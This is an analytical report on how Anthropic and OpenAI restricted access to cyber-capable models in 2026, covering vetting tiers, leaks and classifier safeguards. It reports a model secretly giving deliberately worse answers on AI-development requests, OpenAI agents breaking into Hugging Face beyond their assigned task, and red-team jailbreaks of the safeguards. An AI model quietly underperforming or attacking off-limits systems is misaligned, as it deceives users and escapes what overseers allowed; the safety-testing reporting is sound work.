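Claude Mythos Preview can search hundreds of files for flaws at once, and running more searches takes only more computing time. But then someone has to reproduce each flaw, a maintainer who knows the code has to design a repair, and everyone who runs the software has to install it. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and by 2026 they were already dealing with large numbers of worthless bug reports that other people had generated with AI. Several told Anthropic that they were badly short of time, and some asked it to send its reports more slowly.

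VulnCheck found that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, did not accept 19 of the 34 published reports on their software as vulnerabilities. By then, Anthropic was claiming that 94% of its findings were real. Both figures could be right if the maintainers accepted some reports as ordinary bugs that did not affect security, but they had to read all 34 to decide. VulnCheck complained that Anthropic had moved the work of checking onto the people with the least time for it.

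Organisations repair code faster when they own it. In three weeks, business customers patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities using Claude Security, a tool built on Anthropic's publicly available models. Anthropic attributed the faster pace mainly to these companies fixing their own software, without relying on volunteers or a disclosure process. Glasswing's partners could also fix their own products, so they may have repaired a far larger share of their flaws than open-source projects did. Palo Alto Networks' latest release, for instance, contained more than five times as many patches as usual.

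Patches also create a short-term danger, because attackers can study a patch to work out what it repairs, then attack anyone who has not installed it. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could do this without human help, in much less time than the days or weeks a skilled researcher used to need. They therefore urged companies to install updates sooner.

Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorganChase, one of the large partners, said that the bank could probably deal with the vulnerabilities in its own applications in "a year or so", which is longer than the three months Amodei estimated. How much a head start helps defenders in the long run depends partly on how many flaws there are to find. The security expert Alex Stamos said in Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* that software might contain a huge but finite number of flaws, which defenders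 could eventually work through, or, more pessimistically, that each new model might uncover kinds of flaw that nobody had imagined. A head start helps much more in the first case, because the repairs last.

### The unauthorised users

A small group gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) first reported this two weeks later, on 21 April. The group belonged to a private channel on the chat service Discord whose members look for information about unreleased AI models. The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration as proof.

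The group gained access without unusual technical skill. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that they guessed the model's web address from the way Anthropic named its other models. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the group used this person's login. They also used information from an earlier data leak at Mercor, a start-up that supplies AI companies with training work.

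Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had found no sign that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond that vendor's environment. The group reportedly still had access on 23 April, when Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) described the case in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*.

The group reportedly used the model for harmless tasks, such as building simple websites, and not for attacks. Anthropic's classifiers looked for dangerous requests, so harmless ones would not have set them off, and nothing in Anthropic's statement suggests that it had noticed the intruders before Bloomberg asked. If the group had started writing exploits, the classifiers should have flagged the requests but would not have blocked them.

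David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people across the partner companies probably had access, and that a leak "was bound to happen". Each new organisation makes another leak more likely, because it brings its own employees, contractors and passwords. Lindner also argued that if a random online forum could get in, China already had. He offered no evidence for that, and it does not follow from this case, because a contractor's employee helped the group.

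Anthropic was in a better position than Stability AI after the Stable Diffusion leak in 2022, because the intruders never had the weights. It could close the route they had used, leaving them with only what the model had already written for them. But with a model that finds zero-days, that could include many working exploits. An attacker who obtained a dozen in two weeks would not need the model again until the software's makers had patched them all.

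The security requirements for organisations that joined in June were sensible, whether or not this incident prompted them. However, Glasswing's needs for broad access and security still conflict. Giving more defenders access means more software gets repaired, but it also creates more ways for unauthorised people to reach the model.

### Computing power and marketing as explanations

Some people suspected that Anthropic withheld the model because it lacked the computing power to run it for everyone. There was some evidence for this. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had more than tripled since the end of 2025, to $30 billion, and that the company had suffered a series of outages and had limited use at peak hours. An internal memo by OpenAI's revenue chief called Anthropic's failure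 to secure enough computing power a "strategic misstep", though OpenAI is a competitor and not a neutral source. Anthropic said that demand had stretched its infrastructure and that computing power was a constraint across the whole industry. It blamed the problems with Claude Code, its programming tool, on three engineering mistakes.

The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* reported that US officials, including the White House adviser David Sacks, also believed Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors. Anthropic answered in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) that "Compute is not a constraint". A few days later, Amodei said that Mythos used a "very tiny fraction" of the company's computing power, and that the company could easily increase this threefold or tenfold.

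These statements are compatible with the ones about stretched infrastructure, because a few dozen organisations could use a small share of Anthropic's capacity while millions of ordinary customers strained the rest. Amodei was answering the government's worry about adding more partners. Tenfold growth from a tiny base would still be far smaller than a general release, so his answer does not rule out a shortage of capacity as one reason for keeping the model from the public.

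The release of Fable 5 in June does not settle whether Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview for security reasons or because it was short of computing power. Anthropic had told Nolan that new capacity from Amazon and Google would arrive in the coming months, and had also said that it was developing stronger safeguards, so either could explain the timing. The best evidence for the security explanation is that the danger was well documented and serious enough to justify the decision by itself. A shortage of computing power may have reduced the sales Anthropic gave up, since it might have struggled to serve more customers, but I doubt outsiders could measure this effect.

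OpenAI's Sam Altman called the promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing", much the same charge critics made about GPT-2 in 2019. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* was sympathetic to people who see Anthropic's warnings as scaremongering to sell its models, and pointed out that Anthropic released a version of the supposedly too-dangerous model to the public two months later. That release came just over a week after Anthropic confidentially filed to sell shares to the public.

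The publicity did Anthropic no harm. But the company had said in April that it wanted to release models of this class once it had better safeguards, and the June release of Fable 5, which had safeguards that Mythos Preview lacked, was consistent with that. Mythos Preview's abilities were also much easier to confirm than GPT-2's supposed threat had been. Mozilla, for example, had patched 271 real vulnerabilities in its browser with the model's help. Lindner was unsure how much of the danger was hype but still thought defenders had less time than before, and someone who thinks Anthropic exaggerated can reasonably agree with him.

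### Organisations without access

All eleven outside launch partners were American, which left other countries' banks and governments worrying about a model they could not test. Canada's finance minister, François-Philippe Champagne, called it an "unknown unknown" under discussion at International Monetary Fund meetings, according to The Next Web (2026). In mid-April Anthropic planned to give selected British banks access within days. The June expansion reached more than fifteen countries, but many more still had no organisation with access.

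At an Anthropic event on 5 May, Dimon, whose bank was a launch partner, spoke of letting people study the model, understand the vulnerabilities and make plans. Banking Dive reported this as a call for Anthropic to release more details, whereas American Banker reported it as praise for what Anthropic had already done.

Smaller companies had less say, and Lindner expected them to suffer most from attacks that use AI because they may not be able to keep up. Small open-source projects were mostly involved in Glasswing as recipients of its reports. By late May, Anthropic had reported flaws in 281 projects, several times the number of organisations that could use the model. It offered maintainers some support, including a partnership with Alpha-Omega, an Open Source Security Foundation project, to help them sort through reports.

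Carlini and colleagues advised defenders without access to start with models that were already public. One of these, Opus 4.6, had found serious vulnerabilities almost everywhere they looked, and they thought many companies could use it to find hundreds. This is good advice, and defenders without access were at less of a disadvantage than the publicity suggested. But it does not help with the subtler flaws that only Mythos Preview could find, which were the reason for giving defenders a head start.

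Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. It could not vet that many by invitation. On 6 October, in a note on the original *Project Glasswing* (2026) announcement, it launched an expanded Cyber Verification Program, through which security teams can apply for three tiers of access. Existing Glasswing members moved into its Specialized Access tier.

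## OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber: access by verified identity

OpenAI began taking applications from security workers for its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026, two months before Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. The programme verifies a user's identity and then relaxes some of the safeguards that apply to everyone else. It now runs under the name Daybreak and includes versions of OpenAI's models that refuse far fewer security requests.

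OpenAI created the programme because its models were rapidly improving at cybersecurity tasks. *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reported that their score on capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles from security competitions, had risen from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. OpenAI promised trusted access for partners and known customers, but according to ITPro the company was still working out the "right boundary" between abilities available to everyone and those limited to approved users.

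Attackers and defenders often ask a model for the same thing. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which could come from a programmer or from someone planning a break-in. OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.3-Codex, with automated monitors for suspicious security work, and admitted that these might get in the way of honest developers. Under the programme, users who verified their identity would meet fewer obstacles, but from the start anyone who wanted a more permissive model had to express interest in an invitation-only scheme.

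### From GPT-5.4-Cyber to GPT-6 Cyber

A week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) set out plans to expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, the first of four models for approved security workers.

| 2026 | Model | First users | Main difference from the general model |
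|---|---|---|---|
| April | GPT-5.4-Cyber | Vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers | Refuses less, and can analyse compiled software without its source code |
| May | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Defenders of critical infrastructure | Refuses less |
| August | GPT-5.6-Cyber | Trusted partners, including Cisco and Cloudflare | Refuses much less, and does better on some specialised tasks |
| November | GPT-6 Cyber | A few approved organisations | Does better on most security tasks, and stays within authorised targets more reliably than earlier cyber models |

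In August OpenAI divided the programme into two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved users the general models with fewer safeguards, and Daybreak Red adds the cyber models. The general model at the time, GPT-5.6 Sol, had two safeguards: a separate system that screened requests, and the model's own training to refuse. Daybreak Blue removed the screening but kept the training.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) measured how much difference this made by counting how many advanced requests, such as building exploit chains or bypassing login checks, the company's models completed. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% for ordinary users and 2.0% for Daybreak Blue users, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. GPT-5.5-Cyber had completed 57.3%, and researchers had complained about its refusals. Passing the Blue check therefore makes almost no difference to the riskiest requests.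 It mainly helps with routine work, such as reviewing code and investigating incidents, which the screening system sometimes blocked by mistake.

OpenAI's cyber models are often not much more capable than its general ones. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less, and did not expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every test. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known flaws into exploits but worse on a test of finding and reporting flaws. OpenAI said GPT-6 Cyber beat its general model, GPT-6 Astra, on most security tasks, but the security laboratory Irregular found the two broadly comparable except on long, multi-step tasks (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*).

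Anyone who can jailbreak a general model, or trick it into ignoring its training, therefore gets much of what approved users get. Vetting is of little use if jailbreaking is easy. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as significantly harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol, based on tests by the company and by outsiders.

### One known flaw at three levels of access

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how the access levels differed in May, using an example about a published flaw in React Server Components, a tool for building websites. It includes the answers from two levels to each of two linked requests.

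The first request was for a program showing that the flaw could be exploited, with written documentation. Defenders use such programs to check that a repair works. For an ordinary user, either the screening system blocked the request and referred the user to the trusted access programme, or GPT-5.5 declined and offered something harmless, such as a tool to check for affected versions. For a verified user, the same model wrote the program and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on.

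The second request was to try the demonstration on a live server at a given address. GPT-5.5 declined even for the verified user, but offered to help check whether the user's own systems were exposed. GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote a program for testing the live server and confirmed on a local test system that the program worked.

A criminal would send the second request, and so would a penetration tester hired by a company to break into its systems. OpenAI's rules allow users to test only systems that they own or have explicit permission to test, but the request didn't show who owned the server. At this level, OpenAI depends on admitting the right people and on noticing quickly if it has admitted the wrong ones.

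OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* has since suggested another use for the first request, which newly approved organisations can send to check that their access is working.

### Getting in

Individuals apply through ChatGPT and must be at least 18. They need a paid plan, stronger account security and a physical security key, which is a small device that proves the account holder is present at sign-in. The company Persona then checks their identity by examining a photo of a government identity document. OpenAI reviews the application and may still reject it. The programme is not open in every region, and individuals can normally apply only for Daybreak Blue.

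Organisations go through a longer process:

1. An administrator submits a form, and OpenAI may ask about the organisation's security skills and planned use.
2. Persona verifies the business.
3. OpenAI makes its own checks and approves the organisation for Blue, Red, both or neither.
4. The organisation switches on access for particular employees or internal projects. It is off by default, and some users must also turn it on before making a request.

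Daybreak Red requires employees to sign in through their organisation's central login system. Access to GPT-6 Cyber requires a further approval, and by default its API accepts requests only from network addresses on an approved list.

OpenAI continues to monitor users after it admits them. Its systems can still block a request, slow it, or send it to another model, and the company can withdraw access. It has also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it flags as potentially high risk, which in effect creates a level of access below the public one.

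Monitoring is harder when customers have a zero-data-retention agreement, under which OpenAI does not store their requests, or when they reach the models through another company's platform. In April, OpenAI warned that permissive models might come with limits in both cases. By late November, it required customers without data retention to set up an arrangement called Private Safety Processing before using GPT-6 Cyber through the API. It offered Daybreak versions of the GPT-5.6 models through Amazon's cloud service, but customers there still needed OpenAI's approval.

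OpenAI doesn't let ordinary members pass their access on to their customers, but it makes an exception for partners. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike and others could build the models into security products and services. This gets the models to many more defenders, but OpenAI then has to rely partly on its partners to know who is using the models and why.

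### Published rules or a hand-picked list

In 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, used the term "differential access" for giving defenders earlier or fuller access to AI than others. OpenAI and Anthropic both do this, but they initially decided who counts as a defender in different ways.

OpenAI argued in April that access should depend on "clear, objective criteria", such as identity verification, and that the process should become more automatic over time. It did not think it practical or appropriate for one company to decide who gets to defend themselves. In Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*, Fouad Matin, a security researcher at OpenAI, said that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. Axios contrasted OpenAI's approach with Anthropic's more restrictive release of Mythos Preview.

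Members of a hand-picked list are easier to monitor, an attacker cannot simply apply to join, and the developer can choose the people who maintain the most important software. But the developer will miss many defenders it has never heard of, and a small hospital or a lone maintainer has no obvious way to ask for access.

Published criteria let many more people in, but attackers can also use them to learn what to fake. OpenAI reduces this risk by keeping some of its checks secret. OpenAI says its support staff cannot override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. An honest applicant who fails therefore can't tell which criterion was the problem, which weakens the claim that the criteria are clear.

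The review also involves a good deal of judgement. OpenAI considers risk, the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which a large security company can show more easily than a newcomer. Willison (2026) observed in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* that people who wanted OpenAI's best security tools still had to fill in an extra application form, and that this did not feel very different from Project Glasswing.

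OpenAI's treatment of its newer models supports Willison's view. By late November, Daybreak Blue reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol and older general models but normally left the standard safeguards in place on Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and both GPT-6.2 models. Users needed Red to reduce refusals on those models, and individuals could not apply for it. OpenAI was testing Astra with some Blue users and said it was working on wider access. In the meantime, most individually verified users got the same refusals from the newest models as unverified users. OpenAI applies something like published rules to its older models but chooses the users of its strongest ones individually, although any business can apply.

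O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, welcomed a head start for defenders but argued that it mainly protects companies that can afford expensive compliance contracts. Those companies depend on open-source software whose maintainers lack such budgets but must deal with the flaws the new tools find. O'Shei puts too much weight on money, since OpenAI says that a purchase does not guarantee access. By April, OpenAI had also given more than 1,000 open-source projects free security scanning, and it has given selected maintainers access to a tool that proposes repairs. But a maintainer working alone cannot apply for Daybreak Red, and Glasswing showed that many maintainers already have more reports than they can handle.

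### Stolen identities and insiders

The physical key protects well against stolen passwords, because a thief would also need the device. The Discord group that gained access to Mythos Preview used the login of someone who worked for a contractor. A borrowed login would not be enough to use GPT-6 Cyber through the API from home, because the request would come from an unapproved network.

A criminal could also apply under a real name, pay someone with a clean record to apply, or set up a small security firm. The identity check confirms that the applicant is the person on the ID card, but not what that person intends to do. Anthropic's original list was much safer in this respect because its members were well-known organisations that Anthropic had approached.

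Neither method protects much against insiders. Once an organisation has access, the developer has to trust every employee who can use the model. OpenAI reduces this risk by requiring organisations to enable access only for particular people and projects. Individual members have no employer watching them, so it makes sense that they get weaker permissions. In both programmes, monitoring is still the main protection against a dishonest member.

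A model can also exceed its permissions when its user is honest. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face while working on an assigned task in the company's test environments. OpenAI based a test on this incident, in which a model gets a difficult task and is surrounded by services that are easy to hack but off limits. Riley reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber attacked something off limits in 5.51% of runs, and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07%. With safety instructions added, GPT-6 Cyber's rate fell to zero. The improvement matters because stricter checks on users would not have prevented the earlier model's attacks.

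### Honest users who lose access

In August some people lost access that OpenAI had already approved. In the forum thread *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), one member wrote on 19 August that Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, had begun rejecting the model the day before, and that the application page said the account might be ineligible. OpenAI later acknowledged a fault in its verification process, apologised, and asked affected users to apply again, but did not promise to readmit them. It had removed their access after correcting the fault, so it may originally have admitted some of them without a proper check.

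Another member got access in April, but their work email address did not qualify for the new account security. In *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, they say they opened a personal account on the advice of OpenAI support and passed Persona's check, but were still refused.

Two complaints are too few to establish how often this happens, but they show that a rule meant to keep thieves out can also exclude an established user, and that passing the identity check is only part of the decision. A company on a short invitation list would probably have a contact to call, while individuals in a programme for thousands get a support queue whose staff cannot change the result. OpenAI could fix much of this by having a person review cases involving users it had previously approved.

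### Results so far

In April, OpenAI gave planned figures for the programme's size and expected that reviewing and verifying users would take time. Its most precise figures are for refusals and flaws found.

By April, Codex Security, a tool that scans code and proposes repairs, had helped fix more than 3,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. In August OpenAI reported using GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs websites' code. An attacker could have combined them to escape one of V8's protective barriers. Google has fixed the vulnerability. The model also found more than 400 flaws that could give an attacker greater control of a computer, all in the kernel (the central program) of a popular operating system.

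*OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reported that researchers had used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox. They also developed working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, of which 588 were previously unknown. That was more than five times as many exploitable Linux flaws as in a July study with GPT-5.6 Sol. Mozilla has released fixes for many of the Firefox flaws.

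These results are impressive, but OpenAI's own researchers produced many of them, so they are better evidence of what the models can do than of what the programme has achieved. In the clearest account from a member, Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of the security company SpecterOps, said that GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to complete tasks that previous models had failed at over several weeks of on-and-off attempts. OpenAI chose to publish this comment, and SpecterOps was an early partner.

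To judge whether identity checks work, outsiders would need to know how many members later broke the rules, how many honest applicants OpenAI turned away, and how many flaws members repaired. A count of misuse like the one OpenAI gave for GPT-3 would help, especially if OpenAI also gave the number of members.

### How a stage became a permanent tier

OpenAI called the February version of the programme a pilot, released GPT-5.5-Cyber as a "limited preview", and expected access to broaden as its checks improved. It has since broadened access, but only among approved users. When it released GPT-6 Cyber in November, OpenAI opened GPT-5.6-Cyber to every organisation in Daybreak Red and planned to extend the new model to all of them over the following weeks.

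GPT-5.5-Cyber will go from preview to retirement without a general release. OpenAI now offers it only to customers who already had access, and will remove it from the API on 1 February 2027. OpenAI releases each new cyber model to a few organisations first, then more widely within the tier, and later replaces it with a successor. The public continues to use general models with the standard safeguards.

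OpenAI considers more than a model's danger when deciding who gets access to it. Under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to assess severe risks, OpenAI rates the cybersecurity abilities of both Astra and GPT-6 Cyber as Critical, the highest level, but it released Astra broadly and restricted GPT-6 Cyber. The Next Web had pointed out in August that the framework governs capability and "does not govern who gets the keys". General release also no longer means that every user gets all of a model's abilities. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI did not make all of Astra's security abilities equally accessible.

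Google and Anthropic have adopted similar divisions. Google, for example, gives vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without the usual security restrictions. OpenAI has also applied the method to biology with GPT-Rosalind. A permanent tier may be easier to justify there, because the argument for a short head start depends on defenders being able to fix the weaknesses the model finds, and weaknesses in the human body take longer to fix than those in software such as a browser.

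## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: one model released in two versions

On 9 June 2026, 63 days after it announced Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public. The model comes in two versions with the same weights. Claude Fable 5 is the public version and has safeguards against its use for hacking and most biology. Claude Mythos 5 is for vetted partners and has some of those safeguards lifted. Mythos 5 went first to the members of Project Glasswing, whom Anthropic told to expect a model comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger. Anthropic charged the same for both versions, $10 for a million input tokens and $50 for a million output tokens. Mythos Preview had cost two and a half times as much.

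### What happens to a blocked request

Fable 5's main safeguards are classifiers that can stop the model from answering. They cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, the development of frontier language models, and distillation, which means collecting a model's answers on a large scale to train a rival. In Anthropic's own apps, a request that sets off a classifier goes to Claude Opus 4.8, then the company's next most capable model, and the user gets a notice. The API refuses by default and gives a reason, but developers can choose to have Opus answer instead.

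According to Anthropic's system card, the cybersecurity filter works in two steps. A probe screens all traffic by monitoring the model's internal activity. It passes anything suspicious to a language model trained to recognise attacks, and both results determine whether the conversation is blocked. Anthropic trained the filter mostly on long tasks, because attackers need them to do large-scale damage. Anthropic also designed it to block some work that defenders do too, such as developing exploits.

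The limit on AI development was hidden at first. When someone asked for help with, say, a system for training very large models, Fable 5 gave a deliberately worse answer without telling the user. The policy analyst Dean W. Ball called this "shockingly hostile", according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the newsletter The Batch. Within two days Anthropic replaced the hidden limit with the visible fallback it used for the other subjects.

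Biology had the broadest filter. Earlier Claude models refused a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, while Fable 5 launched with almost all biology blocked. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons is the ability to replace the scarce experts needed to develop them. It had concluded that the model fell short of this threshold, but found this much harder to judge than with previous models. In one exercise, six biologists, each paired with an AI expert, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the three teams with a general biologist beat all three teams with a specialist. Six teams are too few to prove much, but the result explains Anthropic's caution.

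### How well the safeguards held

Before the release, several outside groups tried to jailbreak the cybersecurity safeguards. Within a few hours, the UK AI Security Institute got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting security flaws. With about two more days, its testers sometimes got the model through several steps of an attack, but they could not reliably complete a long one. Another tester tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on single harmful requests, and none worked. The safeguards therefore protected Fable 5 well against publicly known jailbreaks, but much less well against experts who developed new ones.

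At launch, Anthropic also cited more than 1,000 hours of outside testing in which people were paid for successful attacks but nobody found a universal jailbreak (one that unlocks most or all forbidden tasks). This is less impressive because, according to Anthropic's system card, nearly all of the roughly 100,000 attempts were against Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, and participants could not automate their attacks through the API or go back a step after being blocked. Two attempts succeeded, each on a single fairly simple task. Fable 5 itself received about 2,000 attempts in a private competition, and all of them failed.

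The testing firm Trajectory Labs got further. It spent five days adapting a method that had worked against an earlier version of the safeguards, and then got the protected Opus 4.8 to exploit a flaw in Firefox. Anthropic's own automated attacker, which could start again whenever it was blocked, completed 5% of a set of short hacking tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8, which was already public, with its usual safeguards.

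Anthropic expected the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, and planned to repair them quickly if someone published a universal jailbreak. In June, the US government forced both versions off the market, citing a jailbreak. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*).

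### What ended the restricted stage

In April, Anthropic said it hoped to offer Mythos-level abilities to everyone once it had safeguards strong enough to reliably prevent misuse. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* mentioned this condition on the day of the release. But Anthropic had never said how it would measure "strong enough". It set no maximum success rate for attacks and appointed no outside body to decide.

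On 22 May Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had sufficient safeguards. Eighteen days later it described its own safeguards as "robust enough for a general release". It said it had been improving them for months, and its test results are evidence of progress, but they do not show which result convinced Anthropic that the safeguards were ready. The UK institute was still working on its attack when Fable 5 came out. A firm condition for release would probably have required Anthropic to wait for that work to finish, so the decision to release looks mainly like a judgement.

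Anthropic's written policies did not settle it either. They placed Mythos 5 in the lower of two risk tiers for cyberattacks, so Anthropic added the new blocks by choice. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) made a similar complaint about a later version in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, writing that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by "vibes" whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. Mowshowitz thought most of the decisions were good, but wanted to know what score would have led to a different decision.

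Anthropic ended the restricted stage for programming, office work and most other uses even though open-source maintainers had patched only a small share of the flaws it had reported to them. If Fable 5's safeguards work, Anthropic did not need to wait for the remaining patches, because it never gave the public Mythos's full hacking abilities. The restricted stage continues for building exploits.

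A shortage of computing power still limited who could use the public version. Anthropic included Fable 5 in its subscription plans only until 22 June, after which subscribers would have to buy usage credits until the company had enough capacity. So the suspicion that Anthropic could not serve a Mythos-class model to everyone had some basis. But in June Anthropic dealt with the shortage by charging for use, and it could have done the same in April if capacity had been the only obstacle.

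### What ordinary users lose

In early data, more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions had no fallback, and in those sessions the two versions performed about equally well. But this average covers all users, from novelists who might never set off a classifier to biologists who would have done so constantly in June.

Anthropic published no cybersecurity scores for Fable 5 because the classifiers triggered so consistently that its results would have been nearly the same as those of Opus 4.8. Comparing Mythos 5 with Opus 4.8 therefore gives a rough idea of the cybersecurity capability the public version lacks.

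| Cybersecurity test | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing a known flaw from a description (CyberGym) | 83.8% | 78.1% |
| Finding a new flaw and using it to alter a program's memory, or worse (OSS-Fuzz) | 32.4% | 18.2% |
| Progress towards a full exploit of flaws in Chrome's V8 (ExploitBench) | 78% | 40% |
| Complete exploits of flaws in Firefox 147 | 88.4% | 8.8% |

The fallback model is nearly as good at reproducing known flaws but far worse at turning flaws into working attacks, which is roughly where a safeguard should make the most difference. Ordinary users may get less help than the right-hand column suggests, because Opus 4.8 also blocks some requests.

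The safeguards have also affected work unrelated to hacking. *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, by the software developer who blogs as paddo (2026), reports that in the next release, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 percentage points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. It attributes the gap to the cybersecurity filter reacting to tasks that did not involve security. Earlier, when Fable 5 came back in July, many users thought it had become less intelligent. Outside testers found that the weights had not changed, but that a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

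The gap between Fable and Mythos looks small in version 5.2, at least outside the blocked subjects. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos on a set of scientific computing tasks. Anthropic gives a separate Mythos score only where Fable's safeguards intervene, and none for programming, general computer use or office work. For hacking and protein design, it publishes only the Mythos scores, so customers cannot see how much worse Fable does there.

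How often the filters block legitimate work is harder to establish. In Anthropic's test of harmless questions on sensitive subjects, Fable 5 refused only 0.01% through the API. But the test counted only refusals, so it missed questions that were sent to a weaker model and answered there. The best evidence comes from biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests, while still blocking dangerous research and research with both good and bad uses. If the new filter catches what it should, about six in seven of the earlier fallbacks were unnecessary. Many were for everyday questions, such as how to interpret a laboratory result.

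After the update, Fable 5 still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, which by then was Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that this left Fable 5 unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development.

### Versions 5.1 and 5.2

Anthropic has kept the split through two further releases. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that version 5.1 came out on 1 September at the same base price, with Mythos still limited to vetted partners. Anthropic slightly loosened the restrictions on the public version, letting it do some searching for vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the current pair on 9 November. Both now cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, 20% less than before.

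The larger change is that security workers can now apply for access to Mythos through the Cyber Verification Program, which has had three tiers since October. In June, people needed an invitation.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
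| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, developing exploits | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Two weeks, but reviews are running late |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users | None, and the US government takes part in the review |

All three tiers include Mythos 5.2, each with different safeguards. An individual open-source maintainer can therefore use Mythos for defensive work, whereas OpenAI normally limits its cyber models to organisations. The same model now comes with at least five sets of safeguards (the public one, one for each of these tiers, and one for approved biologists), so "two versions" is now a simplification.

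Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out what applicants must prove. A security-testing firm applying for Red Team Access can show a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for finding a published flaw. A smaller firm without either needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with professional certificates, and a recent contract, test report or client reference. Organisations must also confirm that they run background checks and control the devices their staff use. Honest applicants can see exactly which requirements they don't meet, which isn't possible with OpenAI's checks because some of them are secret. A criminal group could also work through the list, but it would need a year and convincing documents.

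Anthropic warns approved members that its classifiers may still block work that their tier allows. A firm needs separate approval to use Mythos on behalf of clients, and the clients are not allowed to give the model instructions themselves.

Biologists apply through the Life Sciences Verification Program. It was still invitation-only in September, according to the consultancy IntuitionLabs, but organisations can now apply.

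Since June, Anthropic has also kept all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic that comes through other companies' platforms, so that it can detect attacks spread over many requests. It has promised not to train models on this data. Some customers already had agreements under which Anthropic stores nothing, and eligible members of the cyber programme can keep those agreements for now. Anthropic is preparing a system that would run the same monitoring on data held in the customer's own infrastructure.

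### The case for splitting a model by function, and the case against

The case for the split is that a model like this has wide benefits, while its worst dangers are fairly narrow. The payments company Stripe reported that Fable 5 took a day to make a change across 50 million lines of code that would have taken a team more than two months by hand. Keeping the whole model from the public because of its hacking skills would also have prevented this work. Anthropic also argues that starting with a crude biology filter let it release Fable 5 weeks or months earlier than if it had waited for a precise one. *Behold Mythos!* judged the split reasonable while security teams continue their repairs.

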